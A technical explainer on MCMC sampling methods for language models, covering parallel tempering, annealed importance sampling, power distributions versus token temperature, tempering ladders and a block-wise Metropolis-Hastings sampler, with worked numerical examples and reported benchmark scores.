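# Parallel tempering, replica exchange and annealed importance sampling for models with several modes of behaviour

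## Why samplers get stuck between a model's modes of behaviour

Parallel tempering (also called replica exchange) and annealed importance sampling draw samples from a probability distribution that has its mass in several separate regions. Both use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that produce samples by repeatedly making random changes to a current state. Physicists and statisticians developed both methods between 1986 and 2001, largely for disordered magnets and Bayesian models. Researchers have recently applied parallel tempering to language models, where the separate regions can be different ways of answering the same prompt.

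An autoregressive language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

For any prompt, the model defines a distribution over complete answers, and that distribution can have more than one peak. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, for example, answer some reasoning problems by writing code and others by reasoning in words. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) counted the code-based answers on logic puzzles and found fewer of them after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Rewarding format or giving rewards at random made no significant difference. Meta's Llama model almost never wrote code, before or after training. Code and prose are two behavioural modes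 of Qwen2.5. Each mode is a region of texts that holds much of the probability, and the texts between them, which are half program and half argument, are improbable.

Inputs can form modes too. For example, a filter might label both fake invoices and fake lottery wins as fraudulent emails. Changing an invoice into a lottery win one word at a time would produce many nonsensical emails that no one would send. A sampler that explores fraudulent emails by small edits could therefore spend its whole run among the fake invoices.

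### When ordinary sampling is enough

Most questions about what a model does can be answered without these methods. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) points out that drawing tokens one by one from the model's own probabilities samples directly from its distribution over whole texts. Each answer is an exact, independent sample, so there is no current state in which the sampler could get stuck. To find out how often a model writes code, for example, one can generate answers and count those that contain it.

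*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with final answers, sampling each prompt 64 times and grouping the results by frequency. A share f estimated from n independent samples has a standard error of √(f(1−f)/n). If a strategy's true share is 40 per cent, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 64 samples and about half a point with 10,000.

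The position changes when the target distribution, the one whose properties one wants to report, differs from what the model generates. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, list several such targets, among them the powered and the tilted distribution. With π for the target and ∝ for "proportional to", the cases that matter most here are:

- sharpened: π(x) ∝ p(x)^β, with an exponent β above 1, which favours texts that the model already finds probable;
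- tilted by a score r: π(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β r(x));
- conditioned on a classifier's label y: π(x) ∝ p(x) · c(y | x), where c is the probability that the classifier gives to the label.

In each case one can compute the right-hand side for any given text. What one cannot compute is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, because the sum runs over every possible text. Generating token by token from the target would require similar sums over all possible continuations. (Rescaling each next-token distribution separately, which is what the temperature setting of a chatbot does, is cheap but in general gives a different distribution from the sharpened one.)

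Even then, a Markov chain may be unnecessary. For the conditioned target, one can generate texts from the model and keep each with probability c(y | x), which gives exact samples from the target. If one text in fifty is kept, each sample requires generating about fifty texts. This is often preferable to running a chain without knowing whether it has run long enough.

Direct sampling becomes impractical when very few samples survive. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies a borderline case, the probability that a model outputs one particular token on inputs from a simple random source. Direct sampling is also exact here, but an output with probability one in a billion appears on average once per billion inputs. One of the paper's methods therefore runs a Markov chain over inputs that favours those giving the token a high score, then corrects for this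 bias.

The discarding trick fails for the sharpened target. At β = 4 it would keep a text x with probability p(x)³. If the tokens of a 500-token answer have a typical probability of 0.8, p(x) is below 10⁻⁴⁸, and the probability of keeping the answer is below 10⁻¹⁴⁴.

### The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

The standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Geyer (1991), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Maximum Likelihood*, lays out the update as a short recipe. From a current state x:

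1. Draw a candidate x′ from a proposal distribution q(x′ | x). For a language model this might mean keeping the beginning of the text and generating a new ending.
2. Compute the ratio R = π(x′) q(x | x′) / (π(x) q(x′ | x)).
3. If R is at least 1, move to x′.
4. If R is below 1, move to x′ with probability R. Otherwise stay at x and count x once more.

The unknown constant appears in both π(x′) and π(x), so it cancels. The q terms correct for asymmetric proposals. If the sampler proposes x′ from x far more often than x from x′, they reduce the ratio by the same factor. Metropolis and his co-authors had assumed symmetric proposals in 1953, and Hastings added the correction in 1970. The repeat count in step 4 is easy to leave out by accident, but the results are wrong without it, because probable states accumulate their larger share through repeats.

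The algorithm leaves the target π unchanged. If the state already follows π, the probability of being at x and moving to x′ is π(x) q(x′ | x) · min(1, R), which equals the smaller of π(x) q(x′ | x) and π(x′) q(x | x′). Swapping x and x′ gives the same value, so being at x and moving to x′ is as probable as being at x′ and moving to x. The state therefore still follows π after the move.

To converge to π from any starting point, the chain must also be able to reach every region that has positive probability, and it must not return to states in a fixed cycle. Karan and Du's sampler picks a random position in the text and regenerates everything from there on. It meets both conditions because the position may be the first token, which lets the chain move from any text to any other in one step.

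That guarantee concerns runs of unlimited length. How quickly a chain loses its dependence on the starting point, and visits the regions in their correct proportions, goes by the name of mixing. Successive states resemble each other, so n steps are worth fewer than n independent samples. If ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the correlations of some measured quantity with itself one step later, two steps later and so on, and σ² is the quantity's variance, then over a long run

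variance of the average ≈ (σ² / n) · τ, where τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …).

A run of n steps is worth about n/τ independent samples, where τ is the chain's autocorrelation time. Geyer calls a chain rapidly mixing when the correlations between its samples fall off fast enough to keep the variance small, but adds that the term is relative because there is no absolute standard for fast mixing. Karan and Du warn that a chain with a poor starting point or proposal can need exponentially many samples to converge, and that the problem is worse for long texts because they have many dimensions.

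### Three states in a row

A toy example that can be solved by hand shows where a sampler spends its time. Three states in a row have probabilities 0.6, 0.0002 and 0.3998. They could represent "answers in prose", "a muddle of both" and "answers in code". At each step, the chain proposes a move to the left or right with probability 1/2 each, and it stays where it is if the move would take it off the end of the row.

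From the first state, the chain proposes the middle one on half of its steps. It accepts with probability 0.0002/0.6, or 1 in 3,000, so it takes 6,000 steps on average to move. From the middle it always moves on the next step, since both neighbours are more probable. It is as likely to return to the first state as to reach the third, so it needs two attempts on average. The expected crossing time is therefore 2 × (6,000 + 1) = 12,002 steps.

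About 92 in 100 runs of this chain, each 1,000 steps long and started from the first state, would never reach the third, and they would estimate the share of prose at nearly 100 per cent. The chance that ten such runs would all miss the third state, and so agree with each other, is a little over 40 per cent, which is why Geyer does not find agreement between short runs reassuring. Even a million steps give only about a hundred independent samples here, because τ is roughly 9,600.

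Raising all three probabilities to the power β and rescaling them to sum to one gives a new distribution with temperature 1/β. The term comes from physics, where heat makes improbable states more common. An exponent below 1 raises the temperature and flattens the distribution. The ratio of 3,000 between the first state and the middle one then shrinks to 3,000^β, and the same argument as before gives an average crossing time of 4 · 3,000^β + 2 steps.

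| Exponent β | Average steps from first to third state | Shares of the three states | ESS of 1,000 independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,002 | 60%, 0.02%, 39.98% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 221 | 54.5%, 1.0%, 44.5% | 981 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 49.1%, 6.6%, 44.3% | 914 |
| 0 | 6 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 641 |

(ESS, the effective sample size, measures how much the samples are worth after correction back to β = 1. Its formula follows below.)

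At β = 0.25, a crossing takes about 32 steps, down from 12,000. The exponent multiplies the logarithm of the barrier, so moderate flattening gives most of the speedup. The hot chain moves freely between prose and code, but its shares are 49 per cent prose and 44 per cent code, compared with 60 and 40 per cent in the target.

Flattening the distribution helps only to the extent that the hot chain moves faster. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply parallel tempering to language models in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, and they claim an advantage for their extra chains only if the hot chain moves faster. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (2026) states that tempering can considerably reduce the confinement of chains to one mode, but that crossing improbable regions remains difficult.

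### How chains over texts get stuck

A chain over texts can move directly from one mode to another, since a rewrite from the first token can produce any text, but few proposed rewrites are useful. Suppose an answer is 600 tokens long and the choice between code and prose falls at token 12. If the sampler picks its restart position uniformly, only 2 per cent of its proposals can change that choice. Each of those proposals is a new draft, which the sampler must weigh against a current text that many accepted changes may already have made more probable.

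Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the standard sampler mixes slowly because it spreads its restarts evenly, even though the sharpened distribution differs from the model's own mainly at a few clusters of tokens where the model is uncertain. It therefore spends most of its computation on tokens that are nearly certain to come out the same, and mixes too little at the points where the modes diverge.

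Theodoropoulos and colleagues write that in mathematical reasoning, an early mistake can lead to a coherent but wrong solution, and strong sharpening can trap a sampler in that solution. They make this point to motivate their method and cite earlier work for it, so it is weaker evidence than a count of trapped chains would be.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) observed this problem more directly. It ran chains on a language model tilted by ARI, a readability score, and chains with a strong tilt often got stuck in highly repetitive text. The paper suggests parallel tempering as a possible remedy.

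Repetitive text may not always mean that a chain is stuck, because it can be a large mode of the target itself, which a perfect sampler would return too. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that the share of answers ending in repetition rose from 6.7 per cent with ordinary sampling to 13.1 per cent with MCMC on the sharpened distribution with β = 4. That rise alone does not show whether the chain was stuck or the target favours repetition.

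### Importance weights and effective sample size

One way to get from the hot distribution back to the target is to weight the samples. If g is the distribution that produced them, each sample gets the importance weight

w(x) = π(x) / g(x),

and the estimate of any quantity a is the weighted average Σ w(x) a(x) / Σ w(x). Unknown constants cancel here too. For samples from a tempered version of the target, with exponent β, the weight is proportional to π(x)^(1−β).

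In the three-state example at β = 0.25, the weights are 0.682, 0.0017 and 0.503. A thousand independent hot samples contain about 491 from the first state, 66 from the middle and 443 from the third. The weights for each state add up to about 334, 0.1 and 223, which gives the first state the correct share of the total, 60 per cent.

The correction has a price, since the 66 samples from the middle count for almost nothing and the others count unequally. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

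ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. Here it is 914 out of 1,000, so the loss is trivial. The loss is larger for long texts, because the spread of the weights tends to grow with the number of tokens. The formula covers only the loss from weighting. Samples from a chain are also correlated, which reduces the effective sample size by a further factor of τ.

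In *Annealed Importance Sampling*, Neal (1998) writes the same quantity as N/(1 + V), where V is the variance of the weights after scaling them to an average of 1. He warns that the sample variance can be a very bad guide to the true variance, so the observed weights may vary little even when the estimate is wildly wrong. In the toy example, a thousand samples that all come from the first state have identical weights and an ESS of 1,000. Although a low ESS is good evidence of a problem, a high ESS does not rule out errors from regions that no sample has reached.

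### Origins of the two methods

Replica methods began with spin glasses, models of magnets in which random, conflicting couplings between atoms create many local energy minima. Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang published replica Monte Carlo for them in 1986. Their *Replica Monte Carlo Simulation (Revisited)* (2004) describes the method as a combination of two ideas. The first was to simulate copies of the same system at several temperatures at once, so that the hot copies, which equilibrate quickly, could pass information to the cold ones. The second was to flip clusters of spins in two neighbouring copies together. Exchanging the complete states of two copies is a special case of this cluster move. In three dimensions, the simple exchange performed about as well as the cluster version, but in two dimensions the cluster version was much faster.

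Working in statistics, Geyer arrived at the complete exchange in 1991. He wanted to make large steps without detailed knowledge of the distribution, because researchers often cannot find out how many modes there are, let alone design jumps between them. His "Metropolis-coupled" chains run in parallel with different but related distributions, and after each round the algorithm proposes to swap the states of two chains under a Metropolis rule.

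Hukushima and Nemoto (1996), in *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations*, proposed much the same scheme for physics and demonstrated the problem it solves. Their spin glass has a symmetry that forces the overlap between two copies of the system to have a symmetric distribution. After 300,000 steps on a lattice of 16 × 16 × 16 sites, the exchange method produced a symmetric curve. A conventional sampler's curve was far from symmetric after the same number of steps, so that sampler had not reached equilibrium. Few language-model targets have a known answer of this kind against which to check a sampler.

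Annealed importance sampling developed from simulated annealing, which Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi introduced in 1983 for optimisation. Simulated annealing starts a chain at a high temperature and cools it gradually. Neal objected that such a run is not guaranteed to end in each mode with the right probability. This hardly matters when the aim is only to find the best state, but it biases any estimate of how common the modes are. Neal's method, written up in 1998 and published in a journal in 2001, treats a whole cooling run as a single draw from a complicated sampling distribution and computes an importance weight to correct for this bias. The physicist Jarzynski had independently described essentially the same method in 1997, mainly for calculating free energies.

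In replica exchange, each replica keeps its own distribution even with swaps, so Hukushima and Nemoto take plain averages at each temperature. If the coldest replica's distribution is the target, its states need no reweighting, but they are correlated and the run must be long enough. Samples from annealed importance sampling always have weights, and estimates that ignore them are generally wrong. But annealing runs from independent starting points are independent of one another.

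## Choosing the target distribution and the intermediate ones

Before a run can start, the user of parallel tempering or annealed importance sampling has to choose a target distribution and a series of easier distributions that lead to it. The target alone determines what the final samples represent, but the intermediate distributions largely determine whether the sampler reaches the target in a reasonable time.

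### The targets in use

The sharpened target π(x) ∝ p(x)^β, or power distribution, multiplies the gap in log-probability between any two texts by β. At β = 4, a text that the model finds ten times as probable as another becomes 10,000 times as probable. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, derive this target from a trade-off. Among all distributions q over texts, it is the only one that maximises

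β · E_q[log p(x)] + H(q),

where E_q is the average over texts drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy, a measure of how widely q spreads its probability. The first term rewards texts that the model finds probable and the second rewards variety. At β = 1 the best compromise is the model itself. As β grows, the optimum closes in on the single most probable text.

Sharpening also favours short texts, because every further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Theodoropoulos and colleagues give an example with one ordinary token and one end marker, each with probability 1/2 at every step, and a limit of two tokens. The text that ends immediately has probability 1/2, and the two longer ones have 1/4 each. At β = 2, the short text's share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. With a limit of three tokens, its share at β = 2 would be 73 per cent, so the length limit is part of the definition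 of the target.

He and colleagues allow the score r in the tilted distribution π(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β r(x)) to be a reward, a likelihood or the output of a verifier. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) gives the formula a Bayesian reading, with the language model as the prior over texts and the reward factor as the likelihood. Conditioning on a classifier's label is the case where βr is the logarithm of the classifier's probability for that label. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

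A third target multiplies two models, π(x) ∝ p(x) · p′(x). It favours texts that are not too improbable under either model. A text with probabilities of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁶⁰ under the two models gets a weight 10¹⁰ times smaller than a text with 10⁻³⁵ under both. Multiplying a model by itself gives the power distribution with β = 2. He and colleagues also list the quotient p(x)/p′(x), which favours texts that are more probable under the first model than under the second. The quotient needs some care because it can be high even for texts that are nearly impossible under both models. The targets can be combined, for instance by sharpening a model and then tilting it by a reward.

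### Token temperature and the power distribution

A chatbot's temperature setting, or token temperature, raises each next-token probability to the power β and rescales at every step, whereas the power distribution is rescaled only once, over all complete texts. A small tree of tokens shows how much the two distributions can differ.

Suppose a model can give four answers to a prompt. Its first token starts either code (probability 0.4) or prose (probability 0.6). The code has only one continuation and the prose has three equally likely ones, so the four answers have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

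With token temperature at β = 2, the first token's probabilities are squared to 0.16 and 0.36, and after rescaling the probability of code is 0.16/0.52, or 31 per cent. The second step changes nothing because the three continuations of prose are equally probable. For the power distribution, the squares of the four text probabilities are 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. These add up to 0.28, so the probability of code is 0.16/0.28, or 57 per cent.

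| | Model | Token temperature, β = 2 | Power distribution, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code text | 40% | 31% | 57% |
| Each prose text | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| All prose | 60% | 69% | 43% |

Lowering the token temperature has made the most probable text less probable, although people do it to get more probable text. Karan and Du attribute this to the order of two operations. To weight a first token, the power distribution raises the probability of each complete text that starts with it to the power β, then adds up the results. Token temperature adds up the probabilities first, then raises the sum to the power β. Compared with the power distribution, it therefore favours tokens with many less probable continuations over tokens with a few very probable ones.

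*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) proves that the token-temperature and power distributions can be almost disjoint even for texts of two tokens. The construction has the same shape as the tree above. If the first branch has probability 1/11 and one continuation, and the second has probability 10/11 and 10,000 equally probable continuations, then at β = 2 the first branch has a probability of about 1 per cent under token temperature and about 99 per cent under the power distribution.

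There is an exact formula for the gap. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show that the power distribution generates its next token v with probability proportional to

p(v | text so far)^β · ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ p(continuation | text so far, v)^β,

with the sum running over all ways to complete the text. In the tree, ζ is 1 for code and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for prose. Multiplying 0.36 by 1/3 gives 0.12, which restores the correct ratio of 0.16 to 0.12. On the last token there is nothing left to complete, and the two distributions coincide there.

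For longer texts the sum has far too many terms, but ζ(v) is also the average of p(continuation)^(β−1) over continuations that the model generates. Ji and colleagues estimate it this way for the most probable candidate tokens. Dividing one estimate by another introduces a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/M for M sampled continuations, and a standard correction (the jackknife) improves this to 1/M². They report a delay more than ten times shorter than with Karan and Du's Markov chain, but the method only approximates the power distribution. For long continuations the averaged quantity can also vary by many orders of magnitude, so a few samples may dominate the estimate.

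The distinction between the token-tempered model and the power distribution also applies to targets with a reward. *Sampling for Quality* defines one target that multiplies the reward factor by the token-tempered model and another that multiplies it by the power distribution. Papers that report "temperature 0.25 plus a reward" and "β = 4 plus a reward" may therefore have different target distributions.

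### Four kinds of path

A common way to connect an easy distribution π₀ to a target π₁ is the geometric path, which He and colleagues write as

π_s(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(1−s) · π₁(x)^s, with s running from 0 to 1.

Most tempering schemes follow this formula with different choices of π₀. If π₀ is uniform over all texts, the path raises the whole target to the power s. If π₀ is the language model p, the path depends on the target. A target p^β gives powers of p with exponents between 1 and β, a tilted target gives p(x) · exp(sβ r(x)), and a product of two models gives p(x) · p′(x)^s. Schemes that lengthen a prefix or add noise do not follow the formula.

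| Path | Hot end | Exact samples at the hot end | What each rung has to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole probability, down to β = 1 | The model | Yes, by ordinary generation | Log-probability of the text |
| Whole probability, down to β = 0 | Random tokens | Yes, but nearly all gibberish | Log-probability of the text, plus any reward |
| Reward only | The model | Yes, by ordinary generation | Reward of the text |
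| Prefix length | An empty or very short text | Yes, for at most a token or so | Probabilities of the added tokens, and a reward for unfinished text if the target has one |
| Noise | Random symbols | Yes, at full noise | A separate model for each noise level |

**Raising the whole probability.** When the target is a sharpened version of the model, a path that raises the whole probability to a power can stop at the model itself. Theodoropoulos and colleagues use exponents of 1 and above throughout. Moving a text between rungs then requires only its log-probability under the model, which is already computed when the text is generated.

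Going below β = 1 is much less attractive. Suppose a model gives one sensible token a probability of 0.9 at every step and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 99,999 others. At β = 0.5, the sensible token has a weight of 0.95 and the others have a total weight of 100, so only about one token in a hundred is sensible. (The possible continuations are the same after every token, so ζ is constant and the power distribution agrees with token temperature.) A real vocabulary is less uniform, but it has the same long tail. A hot chain that samples random strings moves freely but rarely finds anything a colder chain could use.

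**Tempering only the reward.** When the target is the model's distribution p multiplied by a reward factor, one can leave p unchanged and lower only the exponent on the reward factor, down to zero. This avoids the gibberish that comes from flattening p. The hottest chain then samples from the model itself, which can produce fresh independent samples, and the model's probability cancels when rungs are compared. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) does this in a sampler that carries many partial answers at once. Each chain divides the reward scores by its own temperature, while the language model continues the answers at its usual probabilities. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) also flattens the reward in its hot chains, spaces the temperatures geometrically, and collects samples only from the coldest chain.

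Exact samples at the hot end do not help much if the model almost never produces the texts with a high reward. For example, suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.001 under the model and a reward of 10, and everything else has a reward of 0. The behaviour's share of the distribution is 0.1 per cent at the hot end, 13 per cent with an exponent of 0.5 on the reward factor and 96 per cent with an exponent of 1. If its model probability were one in a billion and its reward correspondingly higher, the behaviour could have the same share of the target, but ordinary generation would hardly ever find it.

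**Lengthening the prefix.** Karan and Du sample from p(x₁…x_k)^β for short prefixes of a text, then for longer ones, until the text is complete. He et al. use the same sequence as a ladder of replicas, ordered from shorter to longer texts. Neighbouring replicas cannot simply exchange their texts, because the lengths differ, so a swap shortens the longer text and generates new tokens to extend the shorter one.

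The drawback is that a prefix distribution ignores what can follow. In the token tree, the first rung gives code 31 per cent, the same as token temperature, and code reaches 57 per cent only with the complete text. If an early token leads to many weak continuations, the short rungs give it too much weight and the longer ones have to correct this. A reward that checks the final answer also cannot be applied to a partial solution.

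**Adding noise.** Jung, Marra and Kuželka (2026), in *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks*, replace temperatures with levels of corruption. Their states are lists of facts that are true or false. At noise level ν, each fact flips independently with probability ν, and the rung's distribution is what one gets by drawing from the target and then corrupting the result:

π_ν(x′) = Σ π(x) · K_ν(x → x′),

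where K_ν(x → x′) is the probability that the flips turn x into x′ and the sum runs over all x. At ν = 1/2 every fact is a coin toss, so the hot end is uniform however sharp the target is. A fixed temperature offers no such guarantee, because its effect depends on the size of the model's scores, and these drift during training.

The sum again has too many terms to compute. Jung and colleagues therefore train one network per noise level on data corrupted at that level, and use the distributions the networks learn as the target and intermediate distributions. Swaps are exact for these learned distributions. The lowest noise level in their experiments is 0.001, so the target is still very slightly corrupted.

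The experiments comparing parallel noising with tempering are less convincing than the idea itself. In one, the sampler places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and the noise ladder ends up with fewer attacks than the tempering ladder. But the temperatures run only from 1 to 1.36, so the hottest chain is barely hotter than the target, while the noisiest rung flips a fifth of the pixels. In another, the target's barrier grows over time while the highest temperature stays at 4. This shows that a fixed ladder can become outdated, but not how a readjusted one would have done. On small molecules, parallel noising beat 500 independent chains with the same type of network, but that test did not include a tempering ladder.

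None of these experiments involved text. Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens, learn from text at many levels of corruption, and those levels might serve as rungs. But Fang and colleagues point out that the exact probability of a complete text is intractable for these models, so one could not compute the usual swap rule directly.

### Temperature changes the proportions of the modes

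Raising a distribution to a power lowers the barriers between its modes, but it can also change their relative probabilities. Suppose behaviour A is a single text with probability 0.5, such as a stock refusal that the model always words the same way. Behaviour B consists of 1,000 different texts with probability 0.0005 each. Each behaviour then has a total probability of 0.5 under the model.

At β = 0.5, the weight of A is √0.5 = 0.71 and the weight of B is 1,000 × √0.0005 = 22.4, so A's share drops to about 3 per cent. At β = 2, the weights are 0.25 and 0.00025, and A's share is about 99.9 per cent. In general, the ratio of A to B is 1,000^(β−1), so even small departures from β = 1 matter. A's share is about 33 per cent at β = 0.9 and 67 per cent at β = 1.1.

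The same arithmetic applies to any mode that spreads a total probability w evenly over n texts. Its weight at exponent β is

w^β · n^(1−β).

Flattening favours modes with many texts and sharpening favours modes with few, regardless of how often the model produces either. The effect grows quickly with length because the number of texts in a mode does. If two 500-token behaviours are equally common at β = 1, but one has 10 per cent more equally probable options at every token, that one is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as common as the other at β = 0.9.

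Mode frequencies from a tempered run are those of the power distribution, not of the model itself. If a sampler at β = 4 returns code in 90 per cent of cases, the model might write code in only 10 per cent.

The shift in proportions also makes the ladder less useful, because a hot rung may hardly ever visit a narrow mode. Suppose one text has probability 0.001 and a billion others share the rest evenly. On average, the single text makes up 0.1 per cent of samples at β = 1, half at β = 1.5, and 99.9 per cent at β = 2. In a ladder from β = 1 to β = 4, the target is therefore concentrated almost entirely on a text that the hot end draws about once in a thousand samples. The cold chain would eventually get the proportions right, but this can take a very long time, because the sampler must first find the narrow mode.

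### Ladders that keep the proportions

Tawn, Roberts and Rosenthal (2018) describe the same effect for continuous distributions in *Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering*. For well-separated bell-shaped modes with weights w and covariance matrices Σ, the weight at exponent β is approximately proportional to w^β · |Σ|^((1−β)/2). The square root of the determinant |Σ| measures the volume a mode takes up and corresponds to the number of texts n. If two equally weighted modes in d dimensions differ in width by a factor σ, the ratio of their weights becomes σ^(d(1−β)), which grows exponentially with d.

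In their first experiment, the target has ten dimensions, a wide mode with 20 per cent of the probability, and a narrow mode, a third as wide, with 80 per cent. By their formula, the wide mode already holds about 99.9 per cent on the first rung above the target, at β = 0.32. A single chain that moved up and down the ladder stayed in the wide mode for the whole run. The change in proportions alone trapped it, because the moves between temperatures had acceptance rates of 0.17 to 0.23, close to the recommended 0.234, and the chain could move perfectly within each mode.

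Their remedy is to use a different tempered distribution,

π_β(x) ∝ π(x)^β · π(μ)^(1−β),

where μ is the peak of the mode to which x belongs. At the peak itself the two factors combine to π(μ), so its height stays the same at every temperature. Away from the peak the distribution still flattens. If all modes have the same shape and differ only in position and scale, they widen by the same factor and keep their relative weights.

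The same happens in the text example. Every text in A or B is as probable as the most probable text in its own behaviour, so A keeps its 0.5 and each text in B keeps its 0.0005. A rare in-between text with probability 10⁻¹², assigned to B, rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.25. This lowers the barrier between A and B, while each keeps almost exactly 50 per cent of the probability.

The gain can be large when the requirements hold. In a second experiment, Tawn and colleagues used a five-dimensional target with four modes of equal weight but unequal width, and estimated the weight of one mode, which is 0.25, in ten runs of each method. Estimates from ordinary parallel tempering ranged from 0.10 to 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.187. Those from the weight-preserving version had a standard deviation of 0.019, but each run took about twice as long.

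But the method needs the peak of every mode, and its practical form also needs the curvature at each peak. Tawn and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that anyone who cannot find the modes has little hope of measuring their relative sizes, and that a search can find them before or during the run. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) objects that such methods do not solve the problem in general, because they need the location and scale of every mode. The objection seems even stronger for language models. A user who suspects two behaviours could search for the most probable text of each and write a rule that assigns every text to one of them. But a behaviour that nobody suspected would get no peak of its own. There is also no reason to expect the modes of a language model to have a common shape.

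*Transport along Local Annealing Paths* (2026) takes a related approach. It gives each component of a mixture its own geometric path and keeps the component weights fixed, so no probability has to move between modes. The paper treats finding the modes, moving within them and estimating their relative weights as three separate tasks, so the weights still have to be estimated.

Adding noise preserves the proportion of samples from each mode without requiring a list of modes. Corrupting a sample does not change which mode it came from, so if 20 per cent of the target's samples come from one mode, 20 per cent of the corrupted samples do too. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* states this for diffusion paths, which gradually add noise to continuous variables, and it holds whatever the relative widths of the modes. The difficulty, which Jung and colleagues also faced, is that nobody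 can evaluate the intermediate distributions exactly. *Diffusion-based Annealed Boltzmann Generators* (2026) compared the noise and tempering paths in an idealised setting where the noisy distributions were known perfectly. The noise path beat the best-tuned tempering path on all targets over a wide range of ladder lengths, although replica exchange got worse again when the ladder had too many rungs. In practice a network has to learn the noisy distributions, and its errors could bring back the distorted proportions that the noise path is supposed to avoid.

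## Moving within one temperature: rewriting part of a text

Each chain on a ladder needs a local move, a way to change its current text without changing the distribution it samples from. For language models, the usual move is to pick a position, keep everything before it, sample a new ending from the model, and accept or reject the result by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. The new ending fits the text before it, whereas a single token replaced in the middle would often not fit the text that follows.

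### The acceptance ratio

Let c be the part of the text that stays, s the current ending and s′ the new one. Suppose the sampler picks every position with the same probability and writes endings from a distribution q. The probability of c cancels, so the ratio for the power distribution is

R = [p(s′ | c)^β / q(s′ | c)] ÷ [p(s | c)^β / q(s | c)].

The formula uses only the cut position that was drawn, even though a cut elsewhere might have produced the same new text. This is valid because the move leaves the target distribution unchanged for each fixed position, and so also for a random one.

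If the model itself generates the endings, R simplifies to (p(s′ | c) / p(s | c))^(β−1). At β = 4, the sampler accepts an ending half as probable as the current one with probability 1/8.

Karan and Du write the endings with token temperature 1/β instead. The proposal then gives each token the probability p(token)^β / Z, where Z is the sum of p(v | text so far)^β over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The powers of p cancel, which leaves

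R = (product of Z along s′) / (product of Z along s).

Z is 1 where the model is certain of the next token and smaller where it is not. With two equally probable tokens and β = 4, for example, Z is 1/8. The rule therefore favours endings with few positions where the model is uncertain.

The earlier example with one code answer and three prose answers shows how accepting or rejecting moves corrects the proposal. At β = 2, token temperature proposes code 31 per cent of the time and prose 69 per cent. After the first token, Z is 1 for code and 1/3 for prose. The sampler therefore accepts every move from prose to code, but only one in three from code to prose. Moves in the two directions balance when code makes up 57 per cent of the samples, which is its share under the power distribution.

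### Long rewrites and short ones

Every rewritten token can raise or lower R, so R varies more for longer endings. Suppose the logarithm of p^β/q is normally distributed across proposed endings of n tokens, with standard deviation 0.1√n. A converged chain then accepts on average 62 per cent of rewrites of 50 tokens, 32 per cent of those of 200 tokens and 5 per cent of those of 800 tokens.

On mathematics problems, the sampler built by Guo and colleagues accepted about 62 per cent of moves when it could cut anywhere in the text, and about 83 per cent when it could cut only within the latest block of 192 tokens. It chose among five candidate endings at each step, so a sampler with one candidate would probably accept fewer moves.

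Short rewrites cannot undo an early choice, such as the proof technique in an example by Zhou and colleagues. To change strategy, the sampler has to cut the text early, which requires a long rewrite, and it is most likely to reject long rewrites.

### The sampler of Karan and Du

Karan and Du reduce this problem by growing the text in blocks. Their sampler writes 192 tokens, makes ten attempts to revise the text so far, then writes the next 192 tokens and repeats, up to a limit of 3,072. Early choices can therefore be revised while the text is still short. In the earlier example of a 600-token answer that commits to code or prose at token 12, each attempt has a 6 per cent chance of cutting early enough in the first block, which falls to 2 per cent by the last. On average, about 1.3 attempts per run reopen the choice, and one run in four never reopens it.

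The closest earlier method Karan and Du name is a 2024 translation sampler by Faria and colleagues, which also rewrites parts of a text but relies on an external reward. Karan and Du's sampler needs only the model's own probabilities. They tested it with β = 4 on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They compared it with the same models trained on mathematics problems using GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

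| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Token temperature 1/4 | Markov chain | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
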